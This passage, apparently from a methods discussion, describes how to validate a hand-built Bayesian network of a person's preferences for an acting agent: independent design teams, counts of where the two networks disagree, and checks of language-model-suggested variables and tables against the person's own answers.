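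A good score on held-out answers wouldn't reveal this, because the same designer wrote the test questions. For a better check, two teams could write the variables and arrows independently, fit both networks to answers from the same people, and count the new cases on which the networks disagree. Frequent disagreement would mean that the choice of designer affects the agent's behaviour more than the data can justify, while rare disagreement would mean that the structure matters less than feared. Participants could also say in their own words what else they considered, which might expose a variable that both teams missed.

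A language model could help the designers by proposing variables or suggesting which ones depend on each other. This would take little effort and might turn up considerations that a small team would miss, but somebody would still have to accept or reject each proposal by hand. Having the language model fill in the tables as well would be riskier. Those rows would be guesses about the person, however sensible they sounded, and the designers should compare them with her own answers to some of the same swaps before an agent acts on the rest.
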